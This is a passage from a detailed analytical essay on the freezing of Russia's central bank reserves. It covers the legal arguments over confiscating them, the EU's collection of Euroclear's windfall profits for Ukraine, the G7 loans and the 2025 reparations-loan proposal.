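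Moving reserves out of dollars was a reasonable plan against the United States acting alone. The EU had openly opposed renewed American sanctions on Iran in 2018, so a Russian official could plausibly expect the two to disagree again. During 2021, the year before the invasion, the central bank cut its dollar share from 21.2 to 10.9 percent and raised its euro share from 29.2 to 33.9 percent, moving money towards the jurisdiction that would freeze most of it.

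Moving out of dollars took most of the money away from American custodians, and common estimates put the amount frozen in the United States at only about $5 billion. But the euros, pounds and yen depended on governments that acted within a week of the invasion. Debtors in the seven sanctioning countries named in the table owed Russia 51.6 percent of the total, or about $316 billion. Holding several currencies could protect Russia in a dispute with one of those governments, but not in a dispute with all of them at once.

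Balliauw calls it a mystery that Moscow did not bring the money home before invading, and suggests that it expected a short war and a weak Western response. That is probably part of the answer. Another part is that no central bank can really bring a euro deposit home. Russia could have bought more gold or yuan, or looked for a custodian in a country unlikely to join the sanctions. But selling €200 billion of bonds in a few weeks would have attracted attention while Moscow was denying that it planned to attack, and would have emptied the first of Nabiullina's cushions.

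### What was frozen and what stayed usable

The dollar values below apply the annual report's shares for 1 January 2022 to its total of $612.9 billion.

| Asset | Share | Value | After the bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euros | 33.9% | $208 billion | Largely frozen, most of it at Euroclear Bank |
| US dollars | 10.9% | $67 billion | Largely frozen, in the United States or with allied custodians |
| Pounds sterling | 6.2% | $38 billion | Largely frozen |
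| Yen | 5.9% | $36 billion | Largely frozen |
| Canadian, Australian and Singapore dollars | 4.5% | $28 billion | Frozen where a bank or custodian in a sanctioning state held them |
| Gold in Russia | 21.5% | $132 billion | Out of reach of the bans, but hard to sell abroad |
| Yuan | 17.1% | $105 billion | Usable where Chinese institutions held them |

The first five rows come to about $376 billion, well above the $300 billion usually cited for the freeze. Some of the money may have been with custodians in countries that imposed no ban, or with international organisations. Some of it was borrowed. The annual report describes deals in which the central bank raised cash from foreign counterparties and placed it elsewhere at a higher rate, so the gross figure is larger than what Russia had to lose.

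Gold was safe from seizure but not much use in an emergency. Importers who owed dollars could not pay in gold, so the central bank would have had to find a foreign buyer first, and the sanctioning states soon made that harder. The UK government (2019) clarified in guidance updated on 25 March 2022 that the British ban also covered transactions involving gold. In June the U.S. Treasury (2022) announced a ban on imports of Russian gold.

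The yuan were more practical, since Russia could pay for Chinese goods with them. Few of them can have depended on debtors outside China, because Russia's claims on China (16.8 percent of the total) nearly matched its yuan holdings. But turning $100 billion of yuan into dollars would have required a bank willing to risk American penalties.

### Why the published totals differ

When the governments acted, they did not know exactly how much they were freezing. A US Treasury spokeswoman said that the American and EU bans covered nearly half of Russia's $630 billion in reserves and that roughly 13 percent of the reserves were in China, according to Sahara Reporters (2022). The Chinese share was already out of date, because the Bank of Russia published such figures at least six months late. On 30 March, the bank announced that it would publish only totals from then on, to reduce the risk from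 sanctions (*Disclosure of Russia's international reserves*, 2022).

The governments that froze the reserves began counting them systematically only in 2023. Switzerland required holders to report by 12 April that year and counted 7.4 billion francs. OFAC set its first reporting deadline for June, and the EU also introduced a reporting requirement.

Published totals still differ. Meduza's *Euroclear rejects Moscow ruling seeking massive damages, keeps Russian assets frozen* gives about €260 billion, Balliauw gives €290 billion, and others give €300 billion. Exchange rates explain part of the range. $300 billion was worth nearly €270 billion in late February 2022 and about €300 billion that autumn, when a euro was worth about a dollar. Bond prices have also changed, the assets have earned interest, and writers don't always say whether they include Russian owners other than the central bank.

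The EU figures are firmer. About €210 billion of the central bank's assets are in the EU. Euroclear Bank holds about €185 billion, and other institutions, including commercial banks, hold the remaining €25 billion or so. Balliauw puts the assets in other countries at €80 billion, which brings the total to the €290 billion he gives. Euroclear Bank's own figures are larger because they also count the assets of other sanctioned owners.

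### The rouble, interest rates and capital controls

A dollar cost about 80 roubles before the invasion and 120 in the second week of March. The central bank admits in its summary of the year that the freeze limited its ability to slow the rouble's fall by selling dollars and euros.

With its reserves frozen, the central bank had to influence how others bought and sold currency. On 28 February it raised its main interest rate from 9.5 to 20 percent to persuade people to keep roubles in the bank. Exporters had to sell 80 percent of their foreign earnings, so oil, gas and metals companies in effect sold currency in the central bank's place. The authorities also reduced demand for foreign currency by restricting transfers abroad and stopping investors from "unfriendly" countries from selling Russian securities. Global Trade Alert's *Department of Treasury prohibits transactions with the Russian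 Central Bank* (2022) also lists a ban on taking more than $10,000 in cash out of the country, from 1 March, and a 30 percent commission on individuals' purchases of foreign currency, from 3 March. The Moscow stock market closed and then reopened in stages.

Meanwhile, Russians were queuing for cash. Demand for it exceeded its peak during the 2020 pandemic, and at the worst point banks had borrowed 10 trillion roubles from the central bank. The freeze did not affect the central bank's ability to supply roubles, which it can create without limit. From the middle of March, households began to return their money to the banks, attracted by deposit rates, some of them above 20 percent.

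The rouble was back to about 80 to the dollar in early April. The central bank cut its rate in steps, returning it to 9.5 percent by 10 June. At the end of June a dollar cost little more than 50 roubles.

### How much the freeze achieved

The US Treasury had said on the first day that the freeze was aimed at Russia's attempts to prop up its falling currency. By that test it worked for about a month. Sceptics can point out that countries need reserves when they spend more foreign currency than they earn, and Russia was earning far more than it spent. Its current account surplus, roughly the excess of its foreign income over its foreign payments, had already reached a record in 2021, according to the Bank of Russia. In 2022 energy prices rose, imports collapsed, and the surplus reached more than $220 billion. The sanctioning governments had chosen to leave this income largely alone. On the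 day it issued Directive 4, the US Treasury also licensed certain energy-related transactions with the central bank, and European countries kept buying Russian gas.

The rouble's recovery is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks. A currency will rise if the state forces exporters to sell dollars and makes dollars hard to buy, and its price is then a poor guide to what people would pay in a free market. Export controls and the departure of foreign companies had also left Russians with less to import, which strengthened the rouble but made them poorer. No one can cleanly separate the effect of the freeze from the effects of the SWIFT removals and the other sanctions of the same week.

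The central bank says its years of diversification significantly reduced the damage. It has an interest in saying so, and the claim is true only of the gold and yuan. The move into euros added to the loss, and the rouble recovered mainly because of export income and capital controls.

The freeze probably did its greatest economic harm in March 2022. After that, it mattered mostly because Russia could no longer draw on some $300 billion if oil prices fell or the war became more expensive, and had to keep its foreign spending closer to its earnings. Cutting off Russia's energy income in the same week as the freeze would have forced it to draw on its reserves just as it lost access to about half of them, but European governments depended on Russian gas for heating and industry and were not prepared to try it.

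## 2022 to 2024: the debate over seizure and the taking of the interest

The freeze kept about $300 billion from Russia but gave nothing to Ukraine, whose government could pay wartime pensions and salaries only with foreign aid. In February 2024 the World Bank, the European Commission, the United Nations and the Ukrainian government estimated that rebuilding would cost $486 billion over ten years. Lawyers had been arguing since the first weeks of the war about whether the states holding Russia's reserves could give them to Ukraine. By the middle of 2024 the United States had passed a law allowing confiscation, and the EU had decided to take only the income that Euroclear Bank earned on the blocked cash.

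### The case for confiscation

Few Western lawyers doubt that Russia owes Ukraine compensation. The main statement of the rules is the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as binding custom. Under Article 31, a state that breaks international law must make "full reparation for the injury". The UN General Assembly applied this rule to Russia in November 2022, by 94 votes to 14 with 73 abstentions. *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/576* (2024) cites that resolution, which recognised that Russia must bear the consequences of its acts, "including making reparation for the injury".

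Collecting the debt is harder because Russia can veto any Security Council resolution like the one that made Iraq pay for invading Kuwait, and no court has jurisdiction over the whole of Ukraine's claim. Supporters of confiscation therefore rely mainly on the law of countermeasures. Philip Zelikow, an American historian and former diplomat, made this argument on the legal website Lawfare in May 2022. In February 2024 a group of international lawyers, including Dapo Akande, Harold Koh, Philippe Sands, Christian Tams and Zelikow, published a joint opinion arguing that the states holding the assets could lawfully transfer them as compensation.

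Russia attacked Ukraine, so supporters have to show that states it did not attack, such as Belgium and the United States, may also respond. The ban on aggressive war is an obligation to the whole international community, and Article 48 lets any state hold the offender responsible for breaking it. Article 54 adds that such states may take "lawful measures" to end the breach and obtain reparation for the victim. The Commission avoided the word "countermeasures" there because its members thought state practice was too limited to settle the matter. Supporters answer that practice has grown since 2001. The EU froze the assets of Syria's central bank in 2012, although Syria had not attacked any EU country, and more than thirty states joined in freezing Russia's.

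A state that takes a countermeasure suspends an obligation it would normally owe, here the duty to respect Russia's immunity. Article 50 lists obligations that countermeasures may never affect, such as the ban on force and the protection of fundamental human rights, and the immunity of state property is not among them. Under Article 49, a countermeasure must aim "to induce that State to comply with its obligations", and paying reparations is one of those obligations. Oona Hathaway, Maggie Mills and Thomas Poston developed this point in *War Reparations*, a 2024 article in the Stanford Law Review. If they are right, governments can keep countermeasures in place after the fighting stops, until Russia pays reparations.

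Supporters of spending the money argue that set-off would meet the requirement of reversibility, which otherwise seems to rule out any such plan. If Belgium passed €100 of Russian money to Ukraine, Russia would owe Ukraine €100 less. Russia would lose an asset and a debt of the same size, just as if it had paid voluntarily. Belgium could then go back to respecting Russian immunity in full.

Some supporters think they do not need to rely on countermeasures. The UN convention on state immunity, which the General Assembly adopted in 2004, protects a state and its property "from the jurisdiction of the courts of another State", and a parliament can move a central bank's bonds into a fund for Ukraine without asking any court. Philippa Webb, a professor of international law, examined this as one possible way to avoid immunity in a 2024 study for the European Parliament. The freeze gives the argument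 some support, since governments imposed it by regulation and few lawyers outside Russia thought this violated immunity.

### The case against confiscation

The same UN convention gives central banks more protection than most other state bodies. A creditor with a court judgment can sometimes seize property that a foreign state uses for business, but Article 21 excludes "property of the central bank or other monetary authority" from that category. Too few states had ratified the convention by 2024 for it to enter into force, though many of its rules reflect customary international law. A state also does not lose its immunity because it has done something terrible. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had broken international law by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts.

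Opponents also reply that immunity would give little protection if a minister could seize by decree assets that a court may not touch. The argument about executive acts would certainly justify too much. If immunity never restrained governments or parliaments, any state could take another's reserves in peacetime without violating it, and governments would not need Russia's aggression as a reason. The International Court of Justice could have clarified the rule in 2023, when it decided Iran's complaint about the American law on the Iranian central bank's bonds, but it held that it had no jurisdiction over that part of the case.

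Treaties may also be an obstacle. Balliauw describes a 1989 treaty between the Soviet Union and Belgium and Luxembourg that protects each side's investments and would let Russia take an expropriation claim to arbitration.

Opponents' best argument is that confiscation cannot be reversed. Article 49 limits countermeasures to "the non-performance for the time being" of an obligation and requires states to take them, as far as possible, "in such a way as to permit the resumption of performance". Ingrid Brunk, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argued on Lawfare in 2023 that confiscation fails this requirement. A government can unfreeze a bond, but it cannot return money that Ukraine has already spent on power stations. In its commentary, the Commission accepts that states cannot always undo every effect of a countermeasure, but warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

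Set-off only partly answers this. It assumes a debt of known size, and in 2024 no tribunal had determined how much Russia owed. A register of damage in The Hague was collecting Ukrainian claims but could not award compensation. Without a ruling, the governments taking the money would also be deciding the size of the debt. Confiscation would also give Russia less reason to change its behaviour, because a government that has permanently lost its reserves cannot bargain for their return as Iran did.

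The objection from precedent is more political than legal. Poland and Greece have demanded compensation from Germany for the Second World War, and many governments consider the 2003 American and British invasion of Iraq illegal. If states could seize any reserves within reach to settle such claims as they saw fit, central banks would have reason to keep their reserves elsewhere. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, warned in April 2024 that moving from freezing to confiscating the assets could break the international order that Western governments wanted Russia to respect.

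On balance, the law in 2024 comfortably supported the freeze but not confiscation. Confiscation could be justified as a countermeasure only if three disputed propositions were all true: that states that had not been attacked could take countermeasures, that collecting a debt counts as inducing the debtor to pay it, and that set-off makes spending the reserves reversible. An independent award against Russia for more than the value of the reserves would considerably strengthen the third proposition, because Russia could no longer say that its opponents had invented the debt.

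### The American power to confiscate

The 2001 American law that let Bush confiscate Iraqi money did not apply to Russia's reserves, because the United States was not fighting Russia. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard constitutional lawyer, and Jeremy Lewin argued in the *New York Times* in April 2022 that the emergency powers act used for the freeze already allowed Biden to give the money to Ukraine. Paul Stephan of the University of Virginia replied on Lawfare that the act allowed the president to freeze the assets but not to seize them. Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, also said that spring that American law did not permit seizure, though by February 2024 she saw a strong case under international law for using the assets.

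Congress gave the president the power to confiscate Russian state assets under American jurisdiction, and to put the proceeds in a fund for Ukraine, through the Rebuilding Economic Prosperity and Opportunity for Ukrainians (REPO) Act, which Biden signed on 24 April 2024. The president must first give Congress 30 days' notice and certify, among other things, that confiscation is in the national interest and that he has meaningfully coordinated with the other G7 leaders. The power expires after five years. The act also bars the release of the assets until Russia stops fighting and either compensates Ukraine or joins a genuine process for doing so.

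Biden left office without using the power, and Donald Trump has not announced any use of it since. Using it would not have raised much money, because so little of the reserves was in the United States. Its supporters hoped that it would encourage European governments to confiscate the reserves they had, which were far larger but would have exposed them to far more lawsuits. An act of Congress can give the president the power to confiscate under American law, but it cannot settle whether confiscation is lawful internationally or protect the United States from a claim by Russia.

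Vladimir Putin responded with a decree on 23 May 2024. It allows the owner of any Russian state property that the United States takes to ask a Russian court for compensation out of American property in Russia, including private investors' shares and other holdings.

### How the blocked cash began to earn billions

European governments found a less risky source of money almost by accident. When the freeze began, the European Central Bank was charging banks 0.5 percent a year to deposit euros, so idle cash lost money. It then raised rates to fight inflation, and by September 2023 it was paying 4 percent. Meanwhile, bonds that Russia owned were maturing, which added to the cash that Euroclear Bank had to invest.

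Euroclear Bank earned €821 million on sanctioned Russian assets in 2022, €4.4 billion in 2023 and €6.9 billion in 2024, according to Interfax's *Доходы Euroclear от замороженных активов РФ за девять месяцев сократились на 6%* (2026). Without a new law, this income would eventually have benefited the company's shareholders, including the Belgian federal government, which holds roughly 12 percent, according to The Brussels Times. In 2023 Belgium became the first to divert any of the income when it decided to use the corporate tax on it to help Ukraine.

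Agreement on the remaining profit took longer, and Balliauw describes long negotiations, mainly with Euroclear, before a compromise in May 2024. Taking a Belgian company's profit looked much less like confiscating foreign reserves than taking the cash itself would have, and the EU could argue that no Russian property had changed hands.

### What the two regulations require

In Regulation 2024/576, of 12 February 2024, the Council of the European Union stated that the 2022 ban did not cover balance-sheet transactions such as Euroclear Bank's own investment of the blocked cash. The ban could have been read to include them, and the Council applied the clarification back to 28 February 2022. Transfers to Russia's central bank, or for its benefit, remained forbidden.

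From 15 February 2024, a central securities depository holding more than €1 million of the central bank's assets had to account separately for the cash that accumulated because of the sanctions and for the income on that cash. It could deduct its costs and its country's ordinary corporate tax, but it could not pay the remaining net profit to shareholders or anyone else until the EU had decided what to do with it.

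The Council of the European Union's *Reglamento (UE) 2024/1469 del Consejo*, of 21 May 2024, requires depositories to pay the EU 99.7 percent of their net profit from the Russian central bank's frozen assets. They keep the other 0.3 percent as an incentive to manage the cash efficiently. Payments are due twice a year until the restrictions on the assets end.

A depository may hold back up to 10 percent of the contribution as a buffer against its own risks. The Brussels law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2024) notes that it can keep more if the national supervisor finds this strictly necessary, though the European Commission can reject that decision. Euroclear Bank must eventually pay the EU any of the withheld money it turns out not to need.

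The cutoff date of 15 February 2024 divided the profit between Ukraine and the depository, which keeps what it earned before then to cover costs and losses. Euroclear Bank had already earned €5.2 billion before tax by the end of 2023. The EU could have tried to claim that income too, but that would have meant taking profit from past years and leaving Euroclear Bank, which would be sued if the arrangement went wrong, with less to meet Russian claims.

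The contribution covers only cash linked to the central bank and bodies acting for it, including the National Wealth Fund. Interest on the blocked cash of other sanctioned Russians appears in Euroclear's totals, but the EU does not collect a contribution on it. The contribution also does not apply to the commercial banks that hold some of the central bank's money. The EU's reason is that cash at a depository normally leaves before the end of the day and earns the client nothing, which is not generally true of deposits at an ordinary bank.

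### From a cash balance to a payment for Ukraine

Suppose Euroclear Bank holds €180 billion of the central bank's cash for a year, invests it at 2.5 percent and has €100 million of deductible costs. The general Belgian corporate tax rate is 25 percent.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Interest on €180 billion at 2.5% | €4,500 million |
| Profit after €100 million of costs | €4,400 million |
| Belgian tax at 25% | €1,100 million |
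| Net profit | €3,300 million |
| Contribution owed to the EU, at 99.7% | €3,290 million |
| Buffer, at 10% of the contribution | €329 million |
| Paid to the EU for Ukraine | €2,961 million |

Euroclear Bank keeps the remaining 0.3 percent of net profit, about €10 million. If Belgium also gives Ukraine the €1.1 billion in tax, as it has promised, total support comes to about €4.06 billion. The two regulations let Belgium collect its tax first and leave its government to decide how to spend it.

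The balance, rate and costs are round numbers, but the result is close to the €3.3 billion that Euroclear set aside for the EU in 2025. InVenture's *Euroclear earns €5bn from frozen Russian assets and allocates €1.4bn to Ukraine* (2026) puts the tax at €1.1 billion. Euroclear paid €1.6 billion of the contribution in July 2025 and expected to pay about €1.4 billion early in 2026, a total of €3 billion, leaving a buffer of about 10 percent.

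Figures for the first quarter of 2026 confirm that Belgium calculates its tax on the profit before the EU contribution is deducted. Belga News Agency reports a contribution of €744 million, a remaining profit of €335 million and Belgian tax of €270 million. The tax is 25 percent of the contribution and remaining profit combined. Belga describes it as falling on the €335 million alone, but that would be a rate of 81 percent.

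Ukraine's income from this source depends heavily on European interest rates. If the rate in the example fell from 2.5 to 1.5 percent, with the same amount of cash frozen, interest would drop by €1.8 billion and the payment to the EU by about €1.2 billion. Belgium would lose €450 million in tax. Central bankers set rates with inflation in mind, so the people managing aid to Ukraine don't control the main factor behind the payments.

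### The payments up to August 2026

| Payment | Period in which Euroclear Bank earned the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 15 February to June 2024 | €1.55 billion |
| April 2025 | Second half of 2024 | about €2.1 billion |
| July 2025 | First half of 2025 | €1.6 billion |
| March 2026 | Second half of 2025 | about €1.4 billion |
| August 2026 | First half of 2026 | €1.4 billion |

The fifth payment reached the EU on 3 August 2026 and brought the total to €8 billion, according to *EU receives €1.4 billion in revenue from immobilised Russian assets* (EEAS, 2026). The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, describes the €8 billion as everything the assets have generated since the freeze. The gross income is much higher, since the annual figures add up to about €20.7 billion in interest from 2022 to September 2026. Most of the gap is Belgian tax and income from before 15 February 2024.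 The rest includes costs, the buffer, interest on other owners' cash, and contributions not yet due. The Belgian tax has also helped Ukraine, so the €8 billion understates the benefit to Ukraine.

Interfax, citing Euroclear's results, reported that the company earned €3.6 billion on sanctioned Russian assets in the first nine months of 2026, 6 percent less than a year earlier. Kommersant's *Euroclear получил €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов РФ* (2026) gives the contribution for the same period as €2.4 billion. Euroclear had reported a contribution of €1.5 billion for the first half, so roughly €0.9 billion is from the third quarter and will be part of the next payment, apart from the buffer.

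The decline in income may be over for now. Interest was 13 percent lower in the first half of 2026 than a year before, but only 6 percent lower over the first nine months, so it must have been higher in the third quarter than in the same quarter of 2025. Euroclear's direct costs from the sanctions and Russia's responses came to €233 million over the nine months, including €162 million set aside for claims in Russian courts.

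At first the EU put 90 percent of the money into the European Peace Facility, a fund outside the EU budget that pays for military aid, and 10 percent into programmes in the EU budget, as RegFollower reported. By August 2026 the Peace Facility received 5 percent, and the other 95 percent went towards repaying loans that Ukraine had already taken out.

### The G7's $50 billion in loans

A few billion euros a year was small compared with Ukraine's needs, and the money would arrive slowly. In June 2024, at a summit in Italy, the G7 leaders agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion and use the future income from the frozen assets to repay it. They called the plan Extraordinary Revenue Acceleration. The United States and the EU each provided about $20 billion, and Canada, Britain and Japan provided most of the rest.

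The lenders raise the money themselves, so no Russian cash goes into the loans. Euroclear Bank pays its contribution to the EU as before. The EU puts most of it into the Ukraine Loan Cooperation Mechanism, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation establishing the Ukraine Loan Cooperation Mechanism* (2024) set up that October. The mechanism gives Ukraine grants to cover what it owes the EU and the other lenders. Ukraine therefore got much of the benefit in advance. In August 2026 the EU announced another €1.4 billion for Ukraine, of which about €1.33 billion was for servicing old loans and only €70 million for new military aid.

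The two payments in 2026 came to about €2.8 billion, of which the mechanism's share is €2.66 billion. At that pace, repaying the €45 billion in loans would take about 17 years if they carried no interest, or about 24 years at an assumed interest rate of 3 percent. Higher European interest rates would speed up repayment, though they could also raise the lenders' own costs.

The lenders therefore need the cash to stay frozen for many years, or need Russia to pay reparations. If a peace agreement returned the reserves early, the income would stop, and Ukraine would still owe the money. The EU borrowed its share from investors and guarantees repayment from its budget, while the other governments would have to decide whether to press Ukraine or accept a loss. In 2024, American officials worried that a single EU member could cut off the income by refusing to renew the sanctions, which required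 a unanimous vote every six months. The EU removed that danger with its transfer ban of December 2025. The loans have also given Western governments a financial reason to keep the assets frozen, which complicates the claim that the freeze exists only to make Russia comply with the law.

### Who owns the interest

The EU has defended the payments from the start by denying that the income belongs to Russia. In 2024 the Council of the European Union stated that depositories would not have to give the extraordinary revenues to Russia's central bank even after the ban ended, so they "do not constitute sovereign assets". *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) extends this claim to the accumulating cash balances themselves. Recital 26, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, states that the balances "do not belong to the Central Bank of Russia".

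The statement about the cash is correct as a matter of property law. But recital 26 also states that the central bank has a claim on the institution holding the cash, and that the regulation does not affect ownership of that claim. Recital 28 calls for rules on "the reimbursement of cash balances" when the measures end. A government that took the cash and cancelled the claim would therefore be confiscating a Russian asset.

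The interest is a harder case, because Euroclear Bank's ordinary terms do not entitle Russia to it. The EU also has a good argument that the party that bears the loss on an investment normally keeps the gain. Euroclear Bank would still owe the central bank the full balance if its investments lost money, and the central bank accepted these terms when it opened the account.

But the terms were written for clients who could take their money out. A central bank that expects to withdraw its cash the same afternoon has no reason to bargain for interest on it. Without the freeze, Russia's central bank would have put the money into new bonds within a day or two and earned something close to what Euroclear Bank earns now. Other rules on frozen money are better for the owner. American regulations generally require holders of blocked funds to keep them in interest-bearing accounts, and the UN let banks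 add interest to Libya's frozen accounts. The EU could have ordered Euroclear Bank to credit the income to the central bank's blocked balance, but it chose to leave the contract as it was and took the resulting profit.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, blurred the distinction when she announced the August payment. "Russia must pay for the destruction it has caused," she said, adding that the EU was using the proceeds to make sure that it did. The regulations depend on the interest belonging to Euroclear Bank, which is also the easier position to defend in court. But if the interest is Euroclear's, Russia has paid nothing, and the €8 billion should not reduce what it owes Ukraine. To count the money towards Russia's debt, the EU would have to explain why it was not Russian to begin with.

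Russia's government treats both the reserves and the income on them as its own. On 14 June 2024, during the summit where the G7 agreed on the loans, Putin called the use of the assets theft and said it would not go unpunished. The central bank later included lost profits in its claim against Euroclear for 18.2 trillion roubles, which it won in a Moscow court in May 2026. "Theft" is a poor description of the payments, because the central bank had no contractual right to the interest that Euroclear Bank earned.

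A claim for damages is more serious because it does not depend on Russia owning the interest. The central bank could argue that the freeze was illegal and that it lost several billion euros a year because it could not invest its money. The EU would answer that the freeze is a lawful response to aggression, and that countermeasures can have effects, such as lost income, that states cannot always undo. That is a strong answer while the war continues. If a court or arbitrators rejected it, the buffer would cover little of the loss. Five payments of 90 percent imply that Euroclear Bank has held back only about €0.9 billion, and the EU has already paid out or committed most of the rest.

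## 2025: the indefinite freeze and the rejected reparations loan

The G7's lenders needed the reserves to stay frozen for perhaps two decades, but the EU's ban was a sanction under its common foreign and security policy, and all 27 governments had to agree to renew it every six months. If one refused and the ban lapsed, Russia's central bank could ask for its cash and Euroclear Bank would have to pay.

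Hungary had already used this power to bargain. In January 2025 its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, held up the renewal until a few days before the deadline, and gave way after the European Commission issued a statement about energy supplies. In November an American peace plan added to the risk that the ban would lapse. According to *Article 122 TFEU*, an analysis from the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies, some of the frozen money would go into American-led rebuilding in Ukraine, with the United States taking half the profits, and some into a joint American and Russian investment vehicle. The United States had no legal power over euros in Brussels, but it needed to persuade only one EU government to block the next renewal, due by 31 January 2026.

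### What Regulation 2025/2600 changed

On 12 December 2025 the Council of the European Union adopted a second ban, Regulation 2025/2600, which does not depend on the sanctions. It is based on Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Council adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation" on a proposal from the Commission. This requires only a qualified majority, which is 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The governments voted in writing nine days after the Commission presented its proposal. Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

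Article 2 prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the central bank's assets or reserves, or those of bodies acting for it. The 2022 ban allows exceptions to protect financial stability, but the new one has no such clause. Read literally, the new ban also covers transfers to Ukraine, so a government could not simply move the central bank's bonds into a reconstruction fund. The EU could still arrange to borrow the cash at Euroclear Bank, because the regulation treats that cash as the depository's own property.

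Article 4 bars anyone in the EU from satisfying a Russian claim over a contract that the ban has affected. It also bars courts and authorities in the EU from recognising or enforcing any court or arbitration decision that Russia obtains in connection with the ban. Russia and its central bank can still ask a court to review whether a refusal to pay them was lawful. These protections end when the regulation ends, and they do not bind judges in Dubai or Hong Kong, where Russia could look for Euroclear Bank's assets.

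Under Article 5 the Commission must review the regulation by 31 December 2026 and every 12 months after that, and report to the Council. The ban does not expire if the Council takes no action on the report. The older sanctions, which remain in force alongside the new ban, must be renewed every six months, and some press accounts mistakenly apply that rule to the ban.

Article 6 sets three conditions for ending the ban, all of which must be met:

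1. Russia stops its war of aggression against Ukraine.
2. Russia pays enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without harmful economic or financial consequences for the EU.
3. Russia's actions in the war have objectively stopped posing a serious risk of severe difficulties to the EU's economy.

A ceasefire alone would therefore not release the money. Even if Russia met all three conditions, the reserves would stay frozen until the Commission proposed an amendment and the Council adopted it by qualified majority. The same majority could probably also end the ban sooner, since a later regulation can change an earlier one. Before December 2025, a single government could free the reserves by withholding its vote. It no longer can, and it also cannot keep them frozen if enough other governments want to release them.

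### The objections to Article 122

Critics mainly objected that the Council had used an economic power to take a foreign policy decision. The treaties require unanimity for sanctions, and almost any foreign crisis has economic costs that a majority could cite to avoid that requirement. Orbán called the vote unlawful. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta supported the ban but, according to SIEPS, added a statement that it should not become a precedent for bypassing unanimity.

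The European Parliament has no vote under Article 122, and it was already suing the Council for using the same article to adopt a regulation on defence loans. National parliaments had little time to examine the ban, and SIEPS found only two, the Finnish and the Danish, that reported starting to do so. The Council adopted five regulations under the article in the twelve years before 2022, then six in 2022 and 2023, most of them about energy.

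The Council's answer takes up most of the regulation's preamble. In 2022 and 2023, annual growth in the median member state was 1.9 percentage points lower than the Commission had forecast before the invasion. Governments spent more than €365 billion between 2022 and 2024 to shield households and companies from high energy prices. The Council also argues that if Russia got its reserves back, it would spend them on the war and on sabotage in Europe, and the EU would pay again through higher defence spending, aid to Ukraine and support for refugees. *The Ukraine Reparations Loan* (Paduano and Tordoir, 2025) describes this use of the article as novel but apparently robust, and notes that the EU's Court of Justice has traditionally given the institutions wide discretion in emergencies.

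The economic argument is strong, since €210 billion would help Russia keep fighting. The urgency is harder to defend. The EU had blocked the money nearly four years earlier, and the regulation's preamble bases the emergency on recent Russian air attacks and airspace violations. It does not mention the more pressing danger, a veto at the January renewal. A judge might accept every figure in the preamble and still doubt that a government's right to veto is an economic emergency. Even if a court annulled the regulation, the reserves would probably stay where they are. SIEPS expects that the court would keep the regulation's effects in place, and the 2022 ban would still apply until its next renewal.

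### How the loan would have worked

With the new ban in place, the EU could consider spending the cash itself. Von der Leyen had proposed a "reparations loan" in September 2025, and later that month the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called in the *Financial Times* for a loan of €140 billion. According to Euronews (2025), a figure of that size came from taking the €185 billion at Euroclear Bank and subtracting €45 billion to cover the G7's loans. Lending out the cash would stop the windfall profits that were repaying those loans, so the EU would need another way to repay them.

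By December the plan had grown to €210 billion because it now included the reserves at commercial banks. Paduano and Tordoir divide the total into €115 billion for Ukraine's defence industry, €50 billion for its budget and €45 billion for the G7 loans.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets out how the reparations loan would work. If Euroclear Bank had €100 of blocked cash on deposit at the National Bank of Belgium, the EU would order it to hand over the €100 in exchange for an EU debt instrument for the same amount. The EU would then lend the €100 to Ukraine, which would have to repay it only if Russia paid reparations.

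| | Owns before | Owes before | Owns after | Owes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Russia | €100 claim on Euroclear Bank | nothing | €100 claim on Euroclear Bank | nothing |
| Euroclear Bank | €100 at the National Bank of Belgium | €100 to the Bank of Russia | €100 claim on the EU | €100 to the Bank of Russia |
| EU | nothing | nothing | €100 claim on Ukraine | €100 to Euroclear Bank |
| Ukraine | claim on Russia for reparations | nothing | €100 in cash, and the claim on Russia | €100 to the EU, if Russia pays |

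The loan would have left the Bank of Russia's position unchanged, which allowed the Commission to deny that it was confiscating anything. Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, said that the loan "will not affect Russia's claim on the financial institutions", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks to clarify terms of future loan to Ukraine*.

The loan would have replaced Euroclear Bank's claim on a central bank with a claim on the EU. A central bank can always create the euros it owes, but the EU has to raise them from taxpayers or investors. The Commission tried to make the two claims equivalent. The EU's debt to Euroclear Bank would fall due every day and roll over until Euroclear Bank needed the money, and accounting rules would treat it as cash. The EU would pay zero interest, the same rate Euroclear Bank owed the Bank of Russia. Commercial banks were an awkward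 exception because, as ThePrint reported, Russia is entitled to the interest on the reserves they hold.

The EU would have borrowed the money one day at a time and lent it to Ukraine, which might never have to repay it. Such an arrangement is safe only while the EU's lender cannot demand repayment, or while a guarantor with enough money has promised to cover any shortfall.

### If Russia pays, if it does not, and if the freeze ends early

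Suppose Russia agrees to pay €100 in reparations. Ukraine has 30 days to pass the money to the EU, the EU repays Euroclear Bank, and once the ban ends Euroclear Bank repays the Bank of Russia, so Russia recovers the €100 it paid. A peace agreement could skip these payments if Russia gave up its claim on Euroclear Bank as reparations, which would cancel all the debts in the table. Either way, Ukraine would have no new money for rebuilding, because it would already have spent the loan during the war. If Russia paid only €40 and the EU were the only lender, Ukraine would hand over the whole €40 and the other €60 would remain outstanding.

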